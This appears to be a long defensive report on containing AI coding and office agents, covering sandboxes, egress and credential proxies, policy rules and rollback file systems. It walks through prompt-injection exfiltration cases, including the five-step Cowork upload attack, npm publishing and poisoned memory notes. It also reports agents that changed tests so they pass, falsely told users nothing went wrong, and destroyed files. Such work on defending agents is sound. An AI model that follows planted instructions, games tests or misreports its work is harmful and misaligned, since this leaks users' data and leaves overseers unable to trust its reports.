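| Arrangement | Still shared with the user or others | What security staff can see | What lasts | Suitable tasks |
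|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account and session (Windows agent workspace, Hazmat) | The kernel, the computer, and the chosen folders | The agent's processes, under its own account | Changes to shared folders and the agent's own files | Operating desktop programs, or working on a familiar project |
| Local virtual machine (Docker Sandboxes, Claude Cowork) | The hardware, mounted folders, and MCP servers on the host | Little from the host without logs or monitoring inside | Changes to writable mounted folders; Docker also keeps installed software | Running unfamiliar code, or office work by people who can't judge commands |
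| Temporary remote container (claude.ai) | The provider's servers, shared with other customers | Nothing through EDR software on the user's computer | No files after the session | Short calculations and work on uploaded files |
| Cloud PC (Windows 365 for Agents) | Company accounts and services the agent can use | Logs that separate agents from people, and a person can take over | Changes in company services; the PC itself is reset | Repeated office tasks in Windows programs |
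| Managed remote workspace (NVIDIA's design) | Company services on the allowlist | EDR inside the machine and records from outside it | The workspace, until its image is refreshed | Long or unattended jobs in a company with security staff |

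## How are network access and secrets controlled?

Even in a virtual machine or on a remote server, an agent can leak the files it was given and misuse the online accounts it can reach. To limit this damage, developers restrict what may leave the workspace and let the agent use a key without holding it.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant has all three because the inbox is private, anyone can send email to it, and the assistant can send messages. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

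A single tool can expose an agent to planted instructions, give it private data, and let it send that data out. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues, where strangers report bugs and could plant instructions. It also gave the agent access to private repositories and let it create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that can carry private data into public view. Coding tools have the same problem. Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor attacked Google's Antigravity code editor by hiding instructions in one-pixel type on a web page. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

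The theft fails if any of the three is missing, however persuasive the planted text is. An agent that reads nothing from strangers never receives the attacker's instructions, one with no private data has nothing for the attacker to steal, and one with no way to communicate can't pass on what it has read. Willison says companies fixed almost all the attacks he has collected, usually by blocking the way data was sent out.

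The hidden comment in the cloned repository is the untrusted content, and the cloud key is the private data. The source code is already public, so if the developer keeps the key and other private files out of the workspace, the agent can use an open network with little risk of theft. A company with a private repository has a harder choice because its source code is also worth stealing.

Removing untrusted content protects less than it seems to, because a user can also bring in an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the instructions were in a prompt that an employee had agreed to run.

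#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

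Property C is broader than Willison's external communication. It includes actions such as deleting a record, so the rule also covers sabotage. Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each pair:

| Pair | Agent | What the designer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up |
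| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | The browser starts without the user's signed-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's production systems | A filter admits data only from trusted authors |

A hijacked agent with an open network could send spam or attack other computers, even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta says that injection has no meaningful impact on an agent without such access. That is true of the user's data, but Meta also lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

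Many useful tasks need all three properties. For example, an agent that repairs a company's private code must read that code, read documentation written by strangers, and download packages. Meta says such an agent shouldn't run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Approval is a weak substitute for removing one of the properties. Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Developers therefore often try to keep the outside connection but limit what the agent can do with it.

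### Levels of egress control

An egress control can block all outbound traffic or inspect each request in detail. Finer rules let the agent do more work, but they require more complicated checks.

| What the rule allows | What it can distinguish | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because it refuses every connection | A package download from a theft |
| Listed addresses | One server's numerical address and port from another's | Different websites at the same address |
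| Listed domains | One website's name from another's | Different functions and accounts on the same website |
| Listed HTTP methods and paths | Fetching a page from uploading a file | Two customers who use the same function |

Blocking all network access, as Codex does by default, is the simplest approach to get right. Address rules work well for a server whose address rarely changes, such as a company's database. They work badly for websites because many unrelated sites share the addresses of one content delivery network, a company that serves web pages on its customers' behalf. A rule that allows a documentation site's address may also allow an attacker's site on the same network.

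Domain rules rely on a proxy that checks each site's name against an allowlist, as in Claude Code's sandbox. Most web traffic is encrypted, so after making the connection the proxy passes along data it can't read. It can record the site and the amount of data, but not which page the program requested or whose account it used.

Even a domain that seems harmless can be used to leak data. The JavaScript package manager npm normally downloads packages from `registry.npmjs.org` and publishes new ones to the same domain. An attacker could plant a file containing an npm access token and instructions to publish the company's source code as a package under the attacker's account. A rule that allows the domain so that the agent can install packages would also let it publish the code.

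A proxy can filter HTTP requests by method and path. The method is the action requested, such as GET to fetch something or PUT to store something, and the path identifies a page or function on the site. If a rule allows GET but not PUT at the npm package site, npm can install packages but can't publish them. To read the method and path, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

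When the proxy decrypts traffic, programs in the sandbox have to trust its certificate, and a program that accepts only the site's own certificate will fail. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it.

Even a GET request can carry data out, for instance in its path. On a package site, this data would normally end up in the site's own logs, which the attacker can't read. But an attacker who owned many packages could, in principle, encode the data in the choice of which ones the agent downloads, then read it from the public download counts. This would be slow and unreliable, like the leaks Lampson described through changes in a machine's load.

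### The approved domain that leaked files

Claude Cowork's network rules contained a mistake of this kind. Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product has to call Anthropic's servers to work. Someone outside the company reported an attack that used this entry:

1. A malicious file enters the folder that the user has shared with Cowork. It contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
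2. Claude reads the file, follows the instructions and opens other files in the folder.
3. Claude calls Anthropic's Files API, a service for uploading files, with the attacker's key.
4. The egress proxy finds `api.anthropic.com` on its list and lets the request through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The proxy worked as Anthropic had designed it, but it checked only the destination, which was the same company whichever account received the files. The attacker therefore didn't need to escape the virtual machine or steal a key. The same weakness could affect an allowlist entry for any site where strangers can open accounts, such as a file-sharing service or a code host.

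Anthropic now advises developers to treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that an agent can reach through that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing its own API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Before adding a domain, a developer should therefore consider what data an agent could send to a stranger's account there.

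A legitimate upload and the attacker's could use the same method and path and differ only in the key, so a rule about methods and paths would have helped only if Cowork could do without uploads. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine for its session. Requests that use a key an attacker has planted in a file are therefore rejected. The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere.

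Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not make the same check. A request with the attacker's key looks like normal use by a paying customer to the server, since only the virtual machine has the information that it came from somebody else's workspace.

Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working if an agent gained administrator rights. The proxy runs inside the guest, so such an agent could presumably disable it more easily. The repair also covers only one domain, so any other approved site with user accounts needs its own check.

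Anthropic says the model layer could not have helped here or in the phishing exercise. That is less convincing in this case, because the instructions were hidden in a file, and developers train models and classifiers to resist that kind of injection. A better model might have ignored the instructions. The repaired proxy, if it works, protects the user even when the model follows them.

### How a credential proxy works

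Cowork's repaired proxy keeps the agent from using an attacker's key. A credential proxy protects the user's own key by keeping it outside the sandbox and adding it to approved requests there, so the agent never holds it.

Nono, the open-source sandbox built on Landlock and Seatbelt, works this way. Its founder, Luke Hinds, described the process to Help Net Security. Suppose an agent has to look up an alert in a company's monitoring service:

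1. The user keeps the real key in secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain or a password manager.
2. Nono gives the agent's tool a phantom credential, a stand-in that is useless to the monitoring service.
3. The tool sends its request with the stand-in.
4. Nono routes the request through a trusted proxy outside the sandbox.
5. The proxy retrieves the real key and puts it into the request only if the destination is an approved service.
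6. The service answers, and the tool receives the alert.

Without the check in step 5, the proxy would replace the stand-in in every request. An injected agent could then send the stand-in to the attacker's server, and the proxy would deliver the real key there.

Nono can also limit each tool call separately. The tool gets access to the files and network destinations the call needs, and that access expires when the call finishes. By contrast, an agent with a session-long key could still use it long after the step that required it. Sophos, a security company, describes Nono as a tool for local development, not for long-running remote agents.

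Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works similarly. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the agent holds a placeholder for each configured API key, and a network gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. Requests to AWS itself don't contain the secret key, but each carries a signature computed with it, which AWS checks. The gateway signs these requests, so the secret never has to enter the sandbox.

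This prevents several of the thefts described earlier. An agent that prints its environment variables, as one did in Dhuri's test, prints only placeholders for these keys. If the developer with the failing test removed the agent's access to `~/.aws/credentials` and used the gateway instead, an agent that obeyed the hidden comment could obtain no AWS credentials that work on the attacker's computer. The gateway protects only the keys the developer has configured, so a forgotten password in a project file is still exposed.

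Hiding the key from the agent is valuable because a stolen key works from anywhere, outside the sandbox's network rules, until someone revokes it. If the agent must go through a proxy to use the key, it can do so only during the session, and the proxy can log or refuse each request.

The agent can still misuse the access that the key gives. If the key can delete servers, a prompt-injected agent can ask the proxy to send a deletion request, and the proxy will add valid credentials to it. The agent may also be able to obtain a real key. AWS users with enough authority can create new access keys, and AWS returns each new secret in its reply, so an agent with this permission could get a working key without ever seeing the original. A developer who uses a credential proxy therefore still has to give the underlying key as few permissions as the task allows.

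A proxy that only replaces placeholders wouldn't have stopped the Cowork attack either. The attacker supplied a complete key, so the proxy would have had nothing to replace and would have forwarded the request to the approved domain unchanged. To stop both attacks, a proxy must keep the user's key out of the sandbox and reject requests that use anyone else's key.

### Rules that look back

Besides restricting destinations and keys, a rule can limit what the agent does with its access. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) argues that developers should enforce such limits at a gateway outside the agent, which should be the agent's only route to the network. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a company whose agent may issue only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The company can then calculate how much it could lose through refunds without knowing which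 prompt injections work.

Brooker's sample rule, which is simpler than that policy, allows a refund if the agent has the right username and the amount is below 500. The rule is written in Cedar, AWS's policy language, which evaluates each request separately, so it would allow a prompt-injected agent to issue 100 refunds of 499, a total of 49,900.

AWS released a second language, Dogwood, in August 2026 to cover such sequences. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a Dogwood rule can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. A rule can check whether something happened within a certain period, count how often it happened, count distinct values, or compute a total.

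Small errors in these rules can defeat them. AWS's two versions of a policy that limits transfers differ by one word, so that one adds up completed transfers and the other adds up requests. Suppose an agent may transfer no more than $5,000 and sends three requests for $2,000 at the same moment. Under the first version, the total is still zero when each request is checked, so all three go through and the agent transfers $6,000. The second version blocks the third request.

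#### Strands Box's shared history

Strands Box applies Dogwood rules to an agent on a developer's Mac. The sandbox uses Seatbelt to block direct access to anything outside it, so the agent has to work through four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP servers and the network gateway. Each checkpoint submits the agent's actions to a policy engine, which denies any that no rule allows. The checkpoints also record activity in a single shared history.

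The shared history lets a rule connect actions by different tools. Suppose an agent is investigating a customer's complaint, and the developer has written a rule against outbound HTTP requests after the agent reads from a customer-data directory:

1. The agent runs a Python script that opens a customer's file.
2. The Python interpreter asks the policy engine, which allows the read and records it.
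3. The agent then runs a shell command that sends a web request.
4. The network gateway asks the engine, which finds the earlier read and refuses the request.

The rule would give the same result if a shell command had opened the file and Python had sent the request. It also enforces a pattern that Meta recommends for tasks that need all three properties at different times. The agent can first use the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection when it starts to read private files. The loss must be permanent because the private data stays in the model's message list after the file is closed.

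AWS uses other rules to limit mistakes and misuse. One lets the agent upload code with `git push` only after the tests pass, and another caps spending through a payments service at $100 a day. In a demonstration, an agent may post to the messaging service Slack up to three times in ten minutes. On the fourth attempt, it gets an error that names the rule, so it can wait instead of looking for another way to post.

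In Strands Box, a developer can list files in a settings file, `box.toml`, for the agent to use directly. The operating system limits access to these files, but reads and writes bypass the policy engine and don't appear in the shared history. If a developer grants the whole project folder this way and it contains a customer list, the agent can read the customer list without triggering the rule against later web requests. To prevent this, the developer has to leave sensitive files off the list in `box.toml` and make the agent open them through the interpreters.

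The history also has to last as long as the data. In AgentCore, AWS's cloud service for agents, Dogwood rules use only events from the current session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts with an empty history. An agent could read a customer's file in one session, save a copy outside the protected directory, and send the copy in the next session. The Rule of Two has the same weakness when files or memory outlast a session, because it counts an agent's properties separately for each session.

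Writing correct rules is a lot of work, and AWS now offers a service called Greenlight to help. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a language model drafts policies from a company's documents and tool logs. The service then uses automated reasoning, a method of logical proof, to look for conflicts and for paths to forbidden resources. People approve the rules before Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore or Strands Box. The automated checks could catch mistakes that a reader would miss, but when AWS released Dogwood, AWS's automated reasoning tools for Cedar did not work on conditions about past events, which a rule about customer files depends on.

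### Following the data itself

A rule based on past events protects data only roughly. Once the agent has read the customer's file, the rule in Strands Box blocks a harmless package download as well as an upload of the file. It may also fail to prevent a theft if the agent got the customer's details from a source the rule's author didn't anticipate, such as an old export in another directory.

Information-flow tracking follows the data instead. The system attaches a label such as "customer data" to the file and copies the label to anything computed from the file. When a program tries to send data, the system checks the data's labels. A package request from a program that never read the file has no label and can go through. A summary of the file has the label, so the system blocks it from being sent to an outside address, even if the agent has renamed it or copied it to a different folder.

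Language models make this difficult because anything in the model's message list can influence its output, and nobody can reliably trace which parts did. Once the model has read the customer's file, a cautious system has to label everything the model writes afterwards, including the name of the next package to download. The system therefore blocks nearly as much as the rule about past events does.

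The tracking becomes more precise if the model doesn't read the sensitive data. For example, the model could write a script that counts complaints by region, and the harness could run it on the file and tell the model only that it finished. The results file would still carry a label, but the model's later commands wouldn't need one. This works better for calculations than for tasks where the model has to understand what a customer wrote.

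The harness has to help track information flow, because it controls what enters the message list and which tool receives each result. EHO Musings, a newsletter, names FIDES as a system that does this tracking and argues that companies can't add such enforcement to an agent from outside. Strands Box requires less work from the developer, who can put an existing agent inside the sandbox and write rules about actions at the sandbox's boundary.

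With either method, a system also needs accurate information about what each tool does. If a tool that claims to format text also uploads it, a policy based on the tool's description won't cover the upload. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code, rather than relying on its description, to find effects such as network access. The tool would then run in a sandbox that checks those effects against a policy.

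## What harm can an agent still do inside its limits?

Suppose the sandbox around the failing test works perfectly, and the agent's commands cannot open the cloud key or contact an unapproved address. The agent can still delete the test instead of fixing it, or leave harmful code in the project folder that the developer will run tomorrow. It can save a note that misleads it next week. If the developer has connected it to a mailbox or a database, it can send the wrong message or delete the wrong records.

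### Damage to the project folder

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and most came from GitHub issues. The collection excludes cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. It contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

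Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the reports gave a location, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project folder. The other 58% stayed inside it, so confining the agent to the folder would not have protected the files.

Some of the agents misunderstood the job. One deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all the project's code. Several made failing tests pass by changing what the tests checked, which is what the developer in the running example has to worry about.

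The researchers also classified the causes of all 290 reports. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed to stop the harm (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Approving everything in advance (80), approving a request that didn't show its effects (31) |

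Prompt injection contributed to only 21 reports, so ordinary mistakes account for far more of this collection than attacks do. Attacks may be underreported, though, because victims can't report a theft they don't notice. In 28 cases, the model failed to follow an instruction because the harness had dropped it from the model's input when shortening a long message list, so a better model would not have helped.

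Agents were poor at noticing the damage. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave the user a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but that figure is bound to be high because the collection only includes harm that people noticed.

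About 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in total or partial permanent loss. Another 31% were easy to repair, often with Git, and 29% took substantial effort to repair. Git can restore only what the user has committed, so it can't recover uncommitted changes or files it was set to ignore, which often include large data files and settings with passwords.

The collection of reports doesn't measure how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these counts may depend more on how many people use each agent than on how safe it is. After the researchers had labelled 100 reports by hand, an agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers reviewed its work.

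*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites one measurement in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in the survey addresses this problem.

### Code that runs after the session

The developer's code editor runs under the developer's own account and opens the same project folder the agent uses. Because the agent doesn't start the editor, the editor doesn't inherit the sandbox's limits.

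Suppose the project uses a formatting package installed in one of its subfolders. The agent runs a build script that contains an attacker's code, and the script alters the package. Inside the sandbox, the altered code can do very little. The next morning, the developer opens a source file, and the editor loads the altered package from the project folder to format the file. The attacker's code now runs with all the developer's permissions, so it can read the cloud key and send it anywhere. The agent may have finished hours earlier, and none of its commands left the sandbox.

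Codex guards against the best-known versions of this attack by keeping `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only. This works for files that only configure or trigger something, because the agent seldom needs to change them. It can't protect the source code and tests, which the agent has to edit and the developer will later run. Installed packages could also be made read-only, but then the agent couldn't add a missing one.

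Agents can also do harm by changing editor settings. Zhong and colleagues found that the harnesses Codex, Cursor and OpenCode let their file-editing tools write anywhere in the project. The reports Zhong and colleagues collected include three in which agents changed the code editor's security settings.

Reviewing the agent's changes helps less with packages than with source files, because developers usually tell Git to ignore installed packages, so `git diff` doesn't show the altered formatter. A developer can avoid this risk by running the project's code only inside the sandbox, including from the editor, or by discarding the agent's copy of the packages and reinstalling them. Both are inconvenient, and reinstalling is safe only if the agent hasn't also changed the list of packages to install.

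### Notes that return in later sessions

An agent's memory can carry an attack from a session with tight limits into one with looser limits. Suppose the hidden comment in the cloned repository contains only an instruction to remember that the test environment needs the cloud configuration uploaded to a certain address. The agent saves a note, but the network is off that day, so nothing leaves the laptop. A week later, the developer turns the network on to install a package. The harness retrieves the note and adds it to the message list, where it looks like something the agent learned from experience.

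The same thing can happen with a file of standing instructions in the project folder, if the agent is allowed to edit it. A user can at least read such a file. Memory is harder to check when it is a summary in the agent's own words, because the attacker's text may no longer appear in it.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose to track where each memory came from. A digital signature on each entry can prove that the agent wrote it, but a poisoned summary passes that check because the agent really did write it. MemLineage therefore records the sources as well:

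1. When the agent saves a memory, the system signs it and records which earlier memories or documents were in use.
2. It gives each of these links a weight from 0 to 1, an estimate of how much the source influenced the new entry.
3. If a chain of links leads back to an outside document and every weight in the chain is above a set threshold, the new entry gets an "untrusted" label.
4. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, a gate checks the memories behind it and refuses if any of them has the label.

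MemLineage still lets the agent use an untrusted memory to answer a question, which is its main advantage over withholding old memories. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, MemLineage stopped all three attacks and kept all four harmless tasks working. Withholding old memories also stopped the three attacks but made all four tasks fail. Signatures alone stopped one attack.

These tests used scripted attacks and no live model, so they show that the mechanism follows its rules but don't measure how often it would succeed in practice. In small live tests, GPT-5.3 Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the uncertainty range for the latter rate extends to 16%. A second model gave a similar result in ten trials, and a third never attempted the action with or without the defence. The checks take well under a millisecond per memory, which is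 negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

The weights let an attacker remove the label by getting the agent to summarize its own summaries often enough. In one of the scripted tests, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each new summary, so the weight of the *k*th link is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1). The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary doesn't get the label, and the system treats it as trusted. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the label on the fifth summary, but would also label more memories that an outside document barely influenced.

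Giving every link full weight avoids this problem, but then briefly viewing a web page counts as much as copying from it. The system also needs a record of each link. When Ouyang and Hou's test left the outside source out of the record, the entry counted as trusted under the default settings and the attack succeeded. A stricter setting, which refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, prevented this in the scripted tests.

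### Misuse of approved services

If the user gives an agent access to a mailbox, the operating system cannot distinguish a reply the user wanted from a message an attacker wanted. Nor can it distinguish intended changes to a database or shared code repository from those caused by an attack or a mistake. Data theft through approved domains is one version of this problem, but an agent can also do harm without leaking anything, such as by paying the wrong person.

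Ouyang and Hou tested such a payment with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The agent, running on GPT-5.3 Codex, had to pay a bill from December 2023. It paid the correct account when nobody interfered, but sent money to the attacker's account when the data it read included an attacker's instruction. Such attacks succeeded in only one of six test pairs, but in all six after the researchers set the agent up to trust workflow records returned by its tools.

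MemLineage's gate stopped all of these attacks. In one version, it compared the recipient and amount with the bill and replaced the attacker's values with the correct ones so the payment could go ahead. This check is finer than an access rule for the bank because it depends on where each value in the request came from. But the correct values came from the benchmark's own answer data, which stood in for a trusted source of invoices. A real system would need a trusted source of correct values, and many tasks, such as replying to a customer's email, don't have one.

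Rashidi's survey describes two other ways to narrow an agent's access to services. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, checks the requests the browser sends rather than the agent's clicks, because any change to a website has to arrive as a request. PORTICO issues permissions that expire when a step of the task ends, so an agent that needed the payroll database for one calculation can't return to it later. Neither can detect an unwanted request that the current permissions allow.

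### How much depends on the model

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when someone plants instructions in their workspace. They built 328 cases from 76 office tasks. Each case had one text planted in one of six places, such as the user's message or the agent's memory. They ran every case with all 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models. Each of the 6,560 runs used a fresh container and invented data.

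In one case, the agent has to write a manual, and the attacker adds a memo that falsely claims the personnel department's authority. The run counts as unsafe if protected employee details end up in the manual or an email. The container doesn't intervene because the agent is allowed to open the files and write the manual.

Agents behaved unsafely in 4,461 runs, or 68.0%. They also completed the task in 97% of those runs, so a user who looked only at the finished document could easily have missed the problem.

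The next table leaves out inconclusive runs, as well as safe runs in which the agent showed no explicit defence and may never have encountered the planted text.

| Where the attacker's text was | Cases | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's long-term memory | 37 | 91.8% |
| A skill | 52 | 86.5% |
| A web page | 69 | 78.3% |
| The user's message | 55 | 76.5% |
| An uploaded file | 85 | 64.5% |
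| An MCP server or similar tool service | 30 | 62.3% |

Memory had the highest rate, which fits the concern about poisoned notes. However, the researchers put the text into memory themselves, so the rate measures what agents do with a poisoned memory, not how easily an attacker can create one. The memory cases also come from only 15 of the 76 tasks. Memory was again worse than uploaded files when the researchers compared the two on the same task, with the same kind of attack and intended harm, but only three tasks allowed this comparison and the uncertainty was large.

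By the same measure, the choice of model affected the unsafe rate much more than the choice of harness did. Averaged over the harnesses, the rate ranged from 60% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged over the models, it ranged only from 73% for OpenClaw to 79% for Codex. In a simple analysis of variance on the 20 published rates, the model accounts for about 94% of the variation, the harness for 3% and particular pairings for 3%. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the pairings, and a few are notable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had a rate of 83% in OpenClaw and 94% in Codex.

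The model isn't necessarily responsible for 94% of the risk, because the calculation compares only four existing harnesses. If all four lack the same protection, its absence causes no difference between them. Zhong and colleagues asked what had contributed to each accident and found a harness problem more often than a model problem. The two results are compatible, because today's harnesses may be about equally bad at stopping these actions. A harness that tracked the source of each instruction might do much better.

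The 68% is not a rate for everyday use, because every run contained an attack. In some cases an attempt counted as unsafe even if it was blocked. Software handled the permission prompts, so no person had a chance to refuse. None of the five models was a Claude model, even in the runs that used Claude Code. The rates are much higher than in Anthropic's published injection tests, but the attacks and the definitions of failure differ too much for a direct comparison.

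### Holding changes back for review

If a boundary can't prevent damage to the project folder, the next best thing is to make the damage reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. They illustrate it with an agent that builds a program containing a malicious package:

1. The agent runs the build command without asking for approval.
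2. The package's script tries to read the user's SSH key. YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user about that particular file, and the user refuses.
3. The script also changes some files. YoloFS stores the new versions separately and leaves the originals alone, although the agent's commands see the new versions.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changes and the refused read.
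5. The agent recognizes the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another package.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

The agent can't accept its own changes or alter the access rules. YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach, including those that Git ignores, so an altered formatter would appear in the final list of changes. Until the user accepts them, an editor outside the session still loads the original package.

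To test whether agents would use the snapshots, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a program that should check the code for errors deletes source files. They also gave the agents 112 simple file tasks to see how often the user would have to step in.

| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User decisions per routine task |
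|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; the user could still reject it in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's sandbox blocked the commands at first, and Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

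In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage with YoloFS, the changes looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent treated this as normal. The user would have had to notice the problem in the final review, which is realistic when each project has 10 to 41 lines of code, as in these tests, but much less realistic after an installation that changes thousands of files. The small projects also made it easier for the other agents to read a script before running it, but most of those agents still did the damage.

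YoloFS barely slows the work. It read and wrote files at speeds within 2% of an ordinary Linux file system's. In a longer test, which involved building and repeatedly changing the Linux kernel, the only notable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end to write more than 100,000 accepted files to the disk. OverlayFS, Linux's built-in layered file system, took 18% longer to do the same work and couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots.

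Other systems focus on fast recovery. According to Rashidi, DeltaBox saves only the differences between successive states of the agent's environment, so it can save or restore a state in less than ten milliseconds. An agent could try several repairs and go back after each failure with no noticeable wait. But DeltaBox doesn't show which files each command changed, so the agent or the user has to find the damage some other way before undoing it.

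A transactional sandbox, also in Rashidi's survey, makes each action either take full effect or leave no trace. Its developers report that, in their own evaluation, it intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and every rollback succeeded. Interception depends on identifying which commands are high-risk, and the commands in Zhong and colleagues' hidden-damage tasks looked routine.

### Effects that rollback can't undo

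Restoring a snapshot recovers only the data that the snapshot system controls. It can't recall a sent email, which is on the recipient's mail server and may already have been read. A payment is in the bank's records, and getting the money back requires a new transaction that the other side may refuse. A secret that has reached the model's provider or an attacker stays known whatever happens to the file.

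Rollback can make such cases worse. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and marks the invoice as paid in a local spreadsheet, and a later step damages the spreadsheet. If the user restores a snapshot from before the payment, the spreadsheet lists the invoice as unpaid even though the bank has already sent the money. An agent that resumes from the restored files may then pay a second time. To prevent this, the payment service has to detect the repeated request, or the agent has to check the bank's records before it continues.

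Actions like these need a check before they happen. YoloFS asks the user when a program tries to read a sensitive file, and blocks the read if the user doesn't answer in time. The user's answer can become a lasting rule for that file or folder. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services could use the same approach, holding reversible changes for review and asking permission before making irreversible ones. A mail program could keep the agent's messages in a drafts folder until the user sends them. But the user would have to read the drafts, and an agent that writes hundreds of messages a day would bring back the approval fatigue that containment was meant to relieve.

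## How can one tell whether a boundary will hold?

According to Codex's documentation, its default sandbox blocks network access, but the developer with the failing test can't be sure that it does so on this laptop. The code that enforces the boundary may have a bug, someone may have misconfigured the rules, or the harness may act on the repository's files before any boundary exists.

These causes need different repairs. Whoever maintains the faulty code has to patch a bug, while the user or administrator can correct a wrong setting. If the harness acts too early, its developers have to change the startup order.

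### Bugs and wrong settings

Rashidi's July 2026 survey of research on coding agents includes four patched flaws that he confirmed in the US National Vulnerability Database. One was a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers and that many agent sandboxes rely on. Runc mishandled an open directory, which let a specially built container reach the host's files. The flaw was unrelated to agents, but a sandbox built on the faulty version had it too, however carefully its owner had written the rules.

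A boundary can also fail even when all its code works as designed. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 command denylists that developers had published on GitHub. A denylist names the commands an agent may not run and allows all others. ShellSieve had a language model propose other ways to achieve a forbidden effect, then tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of bypass.

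Those figures measure how many denylists an agent could get around, not how often agents do so. A longer denylist would close some gaps, but an allowlist or a limit enforced by the kernel is a better fix because its author doesn't have to think of every dangerous command.

### Settings that took effect before consent

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer cloned a repository to review a proposed change. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could define a hook, so a stranger's command could run before the developer had a chance to refuse. The command sandbox would not have helped, because hooks run outside it.

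The other two cases were similar, and Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting local connections the way they treat requests from the internet.

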